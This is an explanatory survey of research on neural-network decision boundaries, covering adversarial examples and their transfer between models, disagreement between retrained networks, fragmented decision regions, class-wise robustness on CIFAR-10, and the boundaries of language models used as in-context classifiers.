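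A misleading gradient can also make a network look safer than it is. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the boundaries roughly where they were but damages the gradient information that attackers use. The formula then gives a large distance although the boundary is still close, and an attack computed on a different network may reach it.

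### Three ways an output can be unreliable

The closer an input is to the boundary, the smaller the change needed to flip its label. Retraining the network can also change the label, and the network's stated probability can misrepresent the chance of an error. These three problems can occur together near a boundary, but each can also occur alone.

In the Bayes error example, with two bell curves centred at −1 and +1, every training run with enough data would put the boundary very close to 0. Each run would label an input at 0.05 as B and correctly give that label a probability of 52.5%. The label is fragile only in that a shift of slightly more than 0.05 would flip it.

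Retraining matters more in the example where A's inputs lie between −2 and −1 and B's between 1 and 2. One run could put the boundary at −0.9 and another at 0.9. Both networks would classify all the data correctly, but they would give opposite labels to every input between the two boundaries. An input at 0 is 0.9 away from each network's boundary, so a small change to it would flip neither label, and both networks could be very confident.

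A network's probabilities can be wrong even if its boundary is in the best possible place. At 0.5 in the bell-curve example, the true probability of B is 73%, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1. If training made all the logits ten times too large, the gap would be 10 and the network would give B a probability of 99.995%. Every label would stay the same, but the network would be nearly certain of B at 0.5 and still be wrong for 27% of the inputs there.

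A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration describes an average over ordinary inputs and does not protect against an attacker. With a gap of 4 and a gradient norm of 10, an attack of length 0.8 would change the gap to −4 if the gradient stayed the same. The network would then give the wrong class a probability of 98%.

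### Training the same network twice

*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists several sources of randomness in training: the network's starting values, the order of the training examples, the sampling of the data and parallel arithmetic on graphics processors. Two runs can reach the same accuracy and still label some test inputs differently, which researchers call churn. Accuracy doesn't show this because it only counts correct labels, so the paper proposes comparing the whole distribution of logit gaps from one run to the next.

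Churn can also grow after training. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) gives the example of online advertising, where a model's outputs determine which data it receives next, so the predictions of two copies can diverge further over time.

Accuracy limits churn among ordinary inputs. Wherever two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so two networks with 5% error each can disagree on at most 10% of the test set. This limit does not apply to inputs that lie between data points.

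Decision boundaries tend to run through areas with few training examples, according to Schneider (2023) in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, so a few examples can determine where they go. As a test, Schneider averaged a network's output for an image with its outputs for the three most similar training images, giving the image itself 88% of the weight. This changed about 1% of the predicted labels on ImageNet. The images whose labels changed were further from their neighbours than the correctly classified ones, as one would expect if the boundary runs through sparse areas, but the difference was small (average distances of 4.15 and 3.99 for one network).

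Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured how often two separately trained networks agree, both on images and at points between them. They picked three random CIFAR-10 training images, drew the plane through them and labelled 2,500 points on it with each network. The agreement score is the share of points that both networks label the same, averaged over 500 such planes. They compared five training runs of each network design.

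| Network | Agreement between runs, standard training | Agreement between runs, training with SAM | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a way of training a network so that small changes to its weights do little harm. It raised agreement for every design but slightly lowered the accuracy of the vision transformer. That transformer was small and trained from scratch, and its low accuracy makes it a poor guide to transformers in general.

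Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, but these networks disagreed on 16.3% of the points in the planes. Retraining therefore changes the labels of points between the images more than the labels of the images themselves. Wider networks, which have more channels in each layer, agreed more, and the widest that Somepalli and colleagues tested agreed the most.

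### When regions break into fragments

Agreement also depends on whether a network is only just large enough to fit its training data, a size called the interpolation threshold. As networks grow, their test error often falls, rises to a peak near this threshold and then falls again. This pattern is known as double descent.

Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with widths from k = 1 to the standard k = 64. They gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, which makes the effect of width easier to see. Test error peaked at about k = 10. At this width the decision regions in the planes broke up into many small pieces, and the locations of the pieces differed between separately trained networks. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer pieces, and their regions varied less from one trained network to another. With correct labels the effect was weaker, but the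 number of pieces still had a small peak near k = 7.

Most of the extra test error at the threshold seems to come from pieces that the data didn't require, rather than from the islands a network needs to fit the wrong labels. The wide networks fitted almost all of the wrong labels too, but with far fewer pieces. Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far each training image was from the edge of its region in ten random directions. Above k = 10, this distance grew with width, even for mislabelled images. The islands around wrong labels were therefore getting larger while test error fell. Because the measurement used random directions, it doesn't show that the wider networks were safer against attacks.

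A high count of pieces in a plane shows that labels change often along the plane, but not that the region is disconnected in the full input space. A plane can cut a single connected region in several places, just as a straight cut across a horseshoe passes through both arms.

In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a different convolutional network and 10% wrong labels. The number of pieces again followed the test error as the network grew, and it also followed the validation error during training. The same pattern appeared when they drew the planes through the network's internal representations. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) found that regions tend to fragment while a network memorises unusual examples, then stabilise once it fits all the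 data. They saw this more clearly in vision transformers than in ResNets.

Mouton and colleagues then tested whether fragmentation predicts which networks will do well on new data. They used a public benchmark of trained image classifiers, divided into eight tasks. In each task, a measure must rank the networks by the gap between their training and test performance, using only training data. A higher score means the measure carries more information about this gap.

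| Measure | Average score on the four held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces | 17.0 |
| Share of the plane given to a foreign class | 25.9 |
| Constrained margin | 27.3 |

In this experiment, the three images that define each plane share a class, and any other class is foreign. Constrained margin, an earlier measure by some of the same researchers, is based on the distance from training images to the boundary. The count of pieces carried some information, but it varied widely, from 2.5 on one held-out task to 37.1 on another. The area of the foreign regions was more useful than their number, which makes sense because a new image will rarely fall in a tiny region. Mouton and colleagues say the cause of fragmentation is still unknown, though their experiments ruled out unusually large network weights.

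### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Retrained networks disagree in many places, but an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which is called transfer. Attackers rely on transfer when they can't inspect the network they want to fool. They train their own network, make an adversarial example that fools it, and try that example on the target.

Similar boundaries can explain why an attack on one network also fools another. Suppose an attacker moves an image in a direction that crosses one network's boundary at a distance of 1.6 and another's at 2.0. An attack of length 1.7 fools only the first network, and an attack of length 5 may fool both. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on how far apart the boundaries are, compared with how far the attack overshoots the first one.

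Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to measure how far images are from models' decision boundaries and how far apart those boundaries are. For a neural network and two simpler kinds of classifier, they moved each test image in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random point with another label. For most pairs of models and most directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the image.

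In the adversarial direction, the neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was on average 0.32 from the first. Adversarial training of the second network increased this separation only to 0.63. Adding the averages gives 1.96 before adversarial training and 2.27 after, both well below the attack length of 5. These averages don't guarantee that an attack transfers for every image, but they explain how one could still fool the adversarially trained network.

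An attacker also has many directions to choose from. If a flat boundary is at distance D, an attack of length ε reaches it only if the cosine of the angle between the attack and the shortest path to the boundary is at least D/ε. For mutually perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/D)² such directions can work. If D is 1 and ε is 5, the limit is 25 directions. Tramèr and colleagues prove that attacks can reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number, if the input has enough dimensions.

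On average, 44 perpendicular attacks fooled the first of two fully connected networks on MNIST, and 25 of them also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these attacks fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 perpendicular attacks transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

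Two classifiers can have similar boundaries even if their gradients at an image differ. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different image classifiers were nearly perpendicular for most images, but that their boundaries aligned well when plotted on a plane. If the gradients were exactly perpendicular and never changed, following one network's gradient would not change the other's logit gap. An attack on one network that also fools the other must therefore rely on the slight alignment between their gradients or on changes in the gradients further from the image. Far from the image, the networks gave different labels, which may be why attacks that aim for any wrong label transfer more easily than attacks that aim for a particular one.

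Attacks don't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. Another possible explanation for transfer is that networks share the internal features that attacks exploit, which a later section examines.

### Regions where retrained networks disagree

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022) looked for adversarial examples that fail to transfer between networks of the same design. They consider networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values, and define an uncertainty region as a connected set of inputs on which at least two of these networks disagree.

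Shu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST, with error rates between 1.2% and 3.5%, and attacked the first. For a single image of the digit 1, each attack had to produce at least 80 to 100 adversarial examples with the same wrong label. They recorded the range of values for each altered pixel across these examples. They then used the widest ranges to define a box, drew 1,000 random images from it and ran them through all ten networks.

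| Attack | Error of the other nine networks on the attack's own images | Error of the attacked network in the box | Error of the other nine networks in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Basic iterative (ℓ∞) | 0% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | 0% | 0% | 0–100% |
| NewtonFool | 62–100% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Momentum iterative | 62–100% | 99.6% | 0–100% |
| Pointwise | 1–55% | 80.9% | 48–97% |

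Each of the six attacks fooled its target network with all of its images, but the images from three attacks fooled none of the other nine networks. In both the Carlini–Wagner and NewtonFool boxes, the attacked network labelled every sampled image correctly, while at least one other network mislabelled them all. Only the pointwise attack, which changes a few pixels drastically, produced a box where every network often failed.

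Shu and colleagues found similar disagreement among five larger networks they trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked one network so that it labelled an aeroplane as a deer. The resulting images fooled one of the other four networks 88% of the time and the remaining three not at all.

These results come from a handful of images, so they don't contradict the averages of Tramèr and colleagues. The Carlini–Wagner attack also searches for the smallest change that works, so it may stop between the first network's boundary and the others'. The size of the changes is hard to judge. The momentum attack's changes have a reported average ℓ2 length of 38.8, but two MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most 28 apart, so the distances must use some other scale. Shu and colleagues say they studied many images with similar results, but they could find only regions that existing attacks reached.

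They also conjecture that these regions are cracks with fewer dimensions than the input space and zero probability, and that the network's function is discontinuous at their edges. This can't be true of the networks they used. Standard convolutional networks compute continuous functions, so the logits cannot jump even where the predicted label changes. If a wrong class has strictly the largest logit at some input, it also has the largest logit throughout a small ball around that input. The regions may be extremely thin, but they have as many dimensions as the input space.

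As a safeguard, Shu and colleagues suggest running several networks and checking an input further whenever any two disagree. This would catch attacks that fool only some of the networks, but it would miss those that make every network output the same wrong label. It would also flag harmless inputs on which the networks disagree.

### Boundaries of language-model classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier without further training, through in-context learning. The user puts labelled examples into the prompt, followed by a new input, and the model predicts its label. The prompt helps determine the decision boundary, so changing the prompt can move the boundary.

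In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped such boundaries by having language models classify pairs of numbers. Each prompt contained up to 256 pairs with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", and the model had to label a new pair. Repeating this for every point on a 50 by 50 grid gave a picture of the decision regions. They tested open models with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

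Zhao and colleagues found that every model they compared produced ragged, fragmented regions with 128 examples, even on the simplest task, where a straight line could separate the classes. More examples raised accuracy without making the regions smooth, and larger models did not have smoother boundaries. Shuffling the same 32 examples or renaming the labels moved the boundary. When the researchers stored one model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 8, the labels flipped mainly where the model had given each class a probability close to 50%. This is expected when the logit gap is small, since a slight change in the computation is enough to reverse it.

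The fragmentation is avoidable in this kind of network. Transformers trained from scratch on such tasks had smooth boundaries. Training an existing model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks also made its boundaries smoother. Another model improved on curved tasks and tasks with three or four classes after training only on tasks with a straight boundary. Adding examples from where the model was least certain helped as well.

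It is unclear how far this applies to text classification. The model receives the numbers as text, so two neighbouring points on the grid need not be close in its internal representation. Zhao and colleagues also tried six datasets of real text, including news topics and hate speech, and found similar raggedness. However, they first reduced each text to two coordinates, which discards most of its meaning, and gave the model only those numbers. The models were also much weaker than those available today.

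*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole answers. It defines a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which the model's two most likely outputs are equally probable. The measure for each prompt is the squared difference between the log-probabilities of these two outputs, which is zero on the boundary. If the output is a single token (a word or part of a word), this is the squared logit gap. It corresponds to the numerator of the distance formula and leaves out the gradient, so it measures how strongly the model prefers its answer, not how small a change to the prompt would alter it.

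Longer outputs are much harder to handle. Liang and colleagues estimate that one 8-billion-parameter model could have about 10^169,790 decision regions, so they sample a limited number of outputs and compare the two most likely ones in the sample. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases, measured against a reference that used 20,000. But an error of 64 could make an exact tie look like a log-probability difference of 8, a probability ratio of about 3,000 to 1. The method is therefore least informative close to the boundary. A tie may also be harmless, for example if the two outputs word the same answer differently.

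When a model's top two outputs are nearly tied, ordinary rounding errors can decide which one wins. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, until the two leading tokens had almost equal logits. They then varied the embedding within planes, by at most 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions, and recorded which token won at each point on a fine grid. Between 15% and 16% of neighbouring grid points had different winners, and each plane contained between 779 and 866 separate regions.

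The true logit gap hardly changes over such a tiny distance, so these fragments come from limited arithmetic precision, not from anything the model has learned. They also occur only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, a condition Islam and colleagues created on purpose. On the ordinary prompts they tested, the gap between the two leading tokens averaged 0.54 to 0.98, depending on the model and dataset. In their measurements, similarly tiny shifts changed the model's internal representation by far less than this, so rounding alone would rarely change the preferred token on those prompts.

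## How close do other classes come to an ordinary input?

You can tell little about the rest of an image's surroundings from its distance to the nearest boundary. A photograph of a cat might be close to a boundary in only one direction, or it might be close to boundaries with several classes over a wide range of directions. The second case is closer to what happens in networks with standard training on CIFAR-10. But the number of classes nearby doesn't determine how easy an image is to attack. Adversarial training pushes the boundaries away, yet it often leaves a more varied mix of classes around the image.

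### Searching in fifty directions

Paiton and colleagues examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. They used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and compared standard training with adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

For each image, they searched for the shortest change that produces a wrong label. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on up to fifty. At step m, the search looks for the change δ_m that minimises

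1/L(x + δ_m) + κ‖δ_m‖

Here L is the loss for the correct class, and κ sets how heavily the length of the change counts. The change must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Any wrong class counts as a success, so the search moves toward whichever is easiest to reach. It may miss a shorter change, so the distances it finds are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest boundary.

Paiton and colleagues report accuracy at several radii for a standard network and an adversarially trained one. Dividing each figure by that network's ordinary accuracy gives the share of the 100 images whose boundary lies within each radius.

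| ℓ2 radius | Standard training, first direction | Standard training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

In the standard network, even the tenth direction reached a boundary within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length alters each number by little more than one of the 255 brightness steps. Adversarial training moved the boundaries several times further away. (The paper's abstract reads as if these distances shrink, but the measurements show that they grow.)

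A boundary could be close along each of these directions but far away between them if narrow spikes of other classes pointed at the image. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace and located the boundary along each one. The distances grew smoothly and slowly as the subspace gained dimensions, and only a few images had a much more distant boundary between the original directions. This counts against the older ideas that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets or come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. The average distances exclude directions that met the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, which made up to 60% of the sample for the standard network.

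A subspace of fifty dimensions gives an attacker many directions to choose from, but it is a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space. Only about 13% of a random change's length lies in such a subspace, so a network can have close boundaries in dozens of directions and still withstand a good deal of random noise.

The result is much weaker on MNIST. For a standard network, the first direction reached a boundary within a distance of 2 for about 98% of images, but the tenth did so for only about 5%. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Paiton and colleagues suggest that the search was harder because MNIST pixels are mostly at the limits of the brightness range.

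Paiton and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier counts of perpendicular attacks, including the 44 that Tramèr and colleagues reported on MNIST. The counting method constructs perpendicular changes to an image and then clips any pixel that falls outside the valid range, which alters the angles between the changes. When they repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two clipped changes were exactly perpendicular. The earlier counts may therefore overstate how many independent directions an attacker has.

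### How the boundaries bend

The search found fifty directions for every CIFAR-10 image, but an exact search would find at most nine, one for each other class, if every boundary were flat. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so a later direction, perpendicular to that path, runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. Either the boundaries curve, the search missed the exact shortest paths, or both. Missing the shortest path to a boundary would leave later directions able to cross that same boundary.

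The curvature of a line at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits it there, so a straight line has curvature 0 and a circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5. A boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along its surface. Many networks use activation functions with a kink, which produce boundaries made of flat pieces joined at folds. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with smooth activation functions for their curvature measurements.

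In one study, at boundary points around 50 images, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more strongly within the subspaces from the researchers' search than within random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter. The training method affected the boundary's distance from the image and its curvature far more than the network design did.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* reported similar results earlier. Near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the boundaries of two older networks were almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. Many of the curved directions were the same for different images. The researchers took 200 of these shared directions and measured how much of the length of different kinds of change lay in the subspace they span. The share was 60% to 64% for adversarial changes, 25% for random noise,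 and only about 10% for the difference between two photographs. Attacks therefore rely on a set of directions to which the network is unusually sensitive, while the differences between photographs lie mostly outside them.

Paiton and colleagues argue that the older formula for curvature is wrong. They tested it on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius, and got large errors. The formula as printed works only if the gradient has length one. A version that rescales the gradient had a mean error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. One spurious zero among ten values would produce exactly this error, so the other nine values were probably right. If the original software rescaled the gradient, the finding that boundaries are mostly flat may still hold.

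The direction of the bending is less certain. Both studies report mostly negative curvature near ordinary images for standard networks, but they seem to use opposite sign conventions, so their results may conflict. Under the older formula, a boundary that wraps around an image like a sphere has negative curvature, while Paiton and colleagues describe a boundary that bends towards the image as positively curved.

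### Whether each class has one region

Somepalli and colleagues found decision regions that broke into many pieces on a plane, but those pieces may connect elsewhere in the input space. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* describes a direct test of whether regions are connected. Given two inputs with the same label, the researchers tried the straight line between them. If it left the region, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point they could find with that label, then repeated this on each half.

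The experiment used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three conditions. The first input in each pair was an ordinary photograph. Depending on the condition, the second was another photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else that an attack had altered to get that label, or random noise altered to get it. The search found a connecting path for every pair, and the paths were close to straight. An attacked picture that the network labels "puma" can therefore change gradually into a real photograph of a puma while keeping that label throughout.

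These regions are connected but not convex. A random mixture of two images from one region stayed in the region about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside it. The path search checked only sampled points along each path, so it could have missed a very thin gap. Testing random pairs also can't rule out small disconnected pieces, for example around mislabelled training images.

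### How training moves the boundary

Training partly determines how close the boundary is to an input. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues tracked the average distance from 1,000 images to the boundary during training in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly applies the gap-over-gradient estimate and moves the image accordingly until its label changes. In a convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, the distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank, even while the test error was still falling. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary.

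The same design kept its boundary much further away when half of each training batch was attacked images. Mickisch and colleagues take this as evidence that the shrinking distance doesn't come from a lack of capacity. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because the test error fell as the distance shrank. They suggest that because the loss penalises mistakes, training pulls the boundary towards misclassified images and leaves it just beyond them once they are corrected. Misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones with both kinds of training. But the boundary was also getting closer to correctly classified images in general, and corrected mistakes could not account for all of that change.

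Burfitt and colleagues estimate the decision boundary's volume, meaning the high-dimensional equivalent of surface area, rather than how far away the boundary is. A thin layer extending ε to each side of a surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, so they draw random points and count how many have a boundary within ε, using the fast gradient sign method to check each point. The count is a lower bound because the method can miss a boundary.

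They sampled boxes around training images and boxes around points where the line between two differently labelled images crosses a decision boundary. In each setting they trained ten networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10, and they varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5.

For convolutional networks, the boundary volume around training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the volume between classes mostly rose with dropout. Fully connected networks followed no single pattern. On FashionMNIST, the volume around training images fell steadily as dropout increased, and accuracy was highest where the volume between classes was highest. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three low points in the volume between classes. The fully connected results are weak evidence of any link between volume and accuracy, because two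 noisy measures that each rise and fall several times will match in some places by chance.

Even the clearer pattern is about accuracy on ordinary images, not resistance to attack. The sampling boxes also extend far from the data. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each pixel could shift by up to 0.05, so a typical sampled point was about 1.6 from its image in ℓ2 distance. In Paiton and colleagues' standard network, the nearest boundary was within 0.25 of almost every image. The volume measure therefore mostly describes the regions around noisy copies of the images.

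Burfitt and colleagues expect junctions to add almost nothing to these volumes. The volume near an ordinary boundary shrinks in proportion to ε, while the volume near a three-class junction shrinks in proportion to ε². A random point near a boundary will therefore rarely be near a junction, although an attacker doesn't choose points at random.

### Which classes surround an image

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class each of the fifty directions reached. They summarised the distribution of these classes by its entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of directions that lead to class k. Entropy is 0 if every direction leads to the same class, and it rises as the directions reach more classes and are split more evenly among them.

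| Class of the image | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
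| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

Adversarial training raised the average entropy of neighbouring classes from 1.52 to 1.70 in ResNet-50 and from 1.59 to 1.66 in the WideResNet. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 but for only six in the WideResNet. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell in the WideResNet. For ships, it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the ResNet-50 change for cats is equivalent to going from 4.8 equally common neighbouring classes to 7.2, and the change for ships to going from 5.7 to 4.0. Each class's figure is based on only ten images, so the results for single classes are fragile.

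The more robust network had slightly more classes near each image, so these results do not support the idea that images are vulnerable because many classes are close to them. Part of the increase may come from distance, because the search has to go further in a robust network and may pass into more regions on the way.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) found that ordinary and attacked images differ in their distances to decision boundaries and in the classes around them. In Mickisch and colleagues' summary, random changes rarely altered the label of an ordinary image but often altered the label of one attacked with the fast gradient sign method. One would expect this if the attack stops just past the boundary.

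He and colleagues then built an attack that moves the input further into the wrong class's region, so that small random changes no longer undo it. The attack evaded a defence that samples only a small ball around the input, but examining the boundaries over a wider area still distinguished its images from ordinary ones. They tested only a few attacks, and their distance measurements on MNIST have the same clipping problem as those of Tramèr and colleagues.

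An image can be close to a decision boundary without looking like a mixture of two classes. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact boundary on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, for networks built from linear pieces. In one FashionMNIST network, points on the boundary between tops and trousers had visible features of both, but in an MNIST network, some points on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3.

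### Some classes are much easier to attack

An average over all classes hides large differences between them. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a set radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the attack fooled the standard network on every image. The adversarially trained version resisted the attack much better on some classes than on others.

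| Class | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

In the standard network, the ordinary error for cats was already about six times the error for cars, although Xu and colleagues describe the differences between classes before adversarial training as negligible. Adversarial training roughly tripled both errors, which widened the gap from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points but left the ratio slightly lower. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports that classes differ under standard training, even though each has the same number of images, and that adversarial training makes the differences worse.

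Xu and colleagues explain the gap with two bell curves of different widths. Suppose class A is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best boundary is at −0.34, where the errors are 4.8% for A and 12.1% for B. An attacker with a radius of 1 can in effect move the centres to −1 and +1. The best boundary is then 0.24, closer to B's centre, because class A is more tightly packed and would now lose more inputs if the boundary stayed where it was. With the new boundary, A's error on unattacked inputs falls to 1.3% and B's rises to 18.9%.

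The model shows how robust training can sacrifice accuracy on the more spread-out class even when the training method has no flaw. It fits the experiment only partly, because it predicts that the easier class will gain accuracy on ordinary inputs, but errors for cars and ships went up. The model also has only two classes, so it can't show whether robust training hurts accuracy on cats because they vary a lot or because they resemble other animals.

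The ranking of classes by robustness is fairly stable across methods. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested four defences against several attacks on CIFAR-10. Cars were always the most robust class and cats the least, which suggests that the images affect a class's robustness more than the choice of defence does.

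Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, found that cats were the weakest class in 13 of 17 more recent robust models. For each image, they measure how far the probability of the correct class exceeds that of the most probable other class, then multiply this by about 1.25 and average the results within each class. Rescaling the logits changes this score without moving the boundary, so it is better read as a measure of confidence than as the guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary that they say it is.

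Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher average scores tend to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes. Scale may explain some of this, because doubling every class's score would also double the gap.

### Do attacks mostly turn cats into dogs?

Tian and colleagues recorded where 1,000 test images of cats ended up when they attacked an adversarially trained network.

| Label given to cat images | Without attack | Under attack |
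|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane, car, ship or truck | 42 | 97 |

Under attack, the most common wrong label was "dog", with 34% of the errors. The five wrong animal classes, including dog, together made up 87%. If the errors had spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, vehicles would have received 44% of them instead of 13%. The proportions were similar without an attack, with 30% of the errors going to dog and 14% to vehicles. The attack mostly made the network's existing confusions more frequent, rather than creating new ones.

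The other datasets showed the same tendency. Under attack, the classifiers mistook similar classes for each other, such as the digits 6 and 8 in house numbers, but rarely mistook animals for vehicles or vehicles for animals.

Classes that look different to people can be similar to a network, for example because their images share a background. Tian and colleagues gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour, and trained a robust network on them. Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the CIFAR-10 cat images with white, the number classified correctly under attack rose from 262 to 403, and the number labelled "dog" fell from 254 to 136. Only the backgrounds had changed, so they accounted for a good part of the cat images' vulnerability.

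Moving the boundary between two similar classes helps one and hurts the other. When Tian and colleagues weakened the robustness penalty for dogs alone, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. Later methods deliberately shift robustness between similar classes. One of them, DAFA, gives each class its own loss weight and attack radius, as described in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). Another, balanced adversarial training, also corrects for the tendency of attacks to push inputs into some wrong classes more often than others.

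### Whether an attacker can reach any class

A table of wrong labels shows which class an attack reached, but not which others it could have reached. An attack that accepts any wrong label tends to produce the easiest one, so an image misclassified as a dog might also have had a region classified as "truck" within the radius.

Tian and colleagues came close to testing this by removing a class. They took 200 cat images that an attack had turned into dogs, retrained the network without any dogs and attacked the images again. This time 119 of the 200 kept the label "cat", so the attack found no other class within the radius for about 60% of the images and found one for the other 40%. These shares are only a rough guide to the original network, because removing a class may also have moved the boundaries between the others.

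Targeted attacks, which aim for a class chosen in advance, show that standard networks offer far less protection. Mickisch and colleagues conclude from the success of such attacks that an adversary can produce almost any label with a suitable small change. The connectedness experiment on CaffeNet relied on this, using targeted changes to push photographs into the classes of other, randomly chosen photographs. Most pairs of classes chosen this way from ImageNet's 1,000 have little in common. The altered pictures still did not look like members of their new class.

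An attacker who will accept any mistake reaches similar classes first, but in a standard network dissimilar classes are within reach too. Adversarial training changes this mainly by moving the decision boundaries farther from the inputs. Many images then have at most one other class within a fixed radius, though a search farther from the same images may still find several.

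## Does separating the classes inside a network make it harder to fool?

Adversarial training pushes decision boundaries away from the inputs, but it needs new attacks at every training step. Changing the network's internal features might be simpler. If the network represents cats and dogs with similar features, a small change to a photograph of a cat may give it the features of a dog, so separating the two classes should make the network harder to fool. Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, describe this overlap as a significant cause of vulnerability, even in adversarially trained networks.

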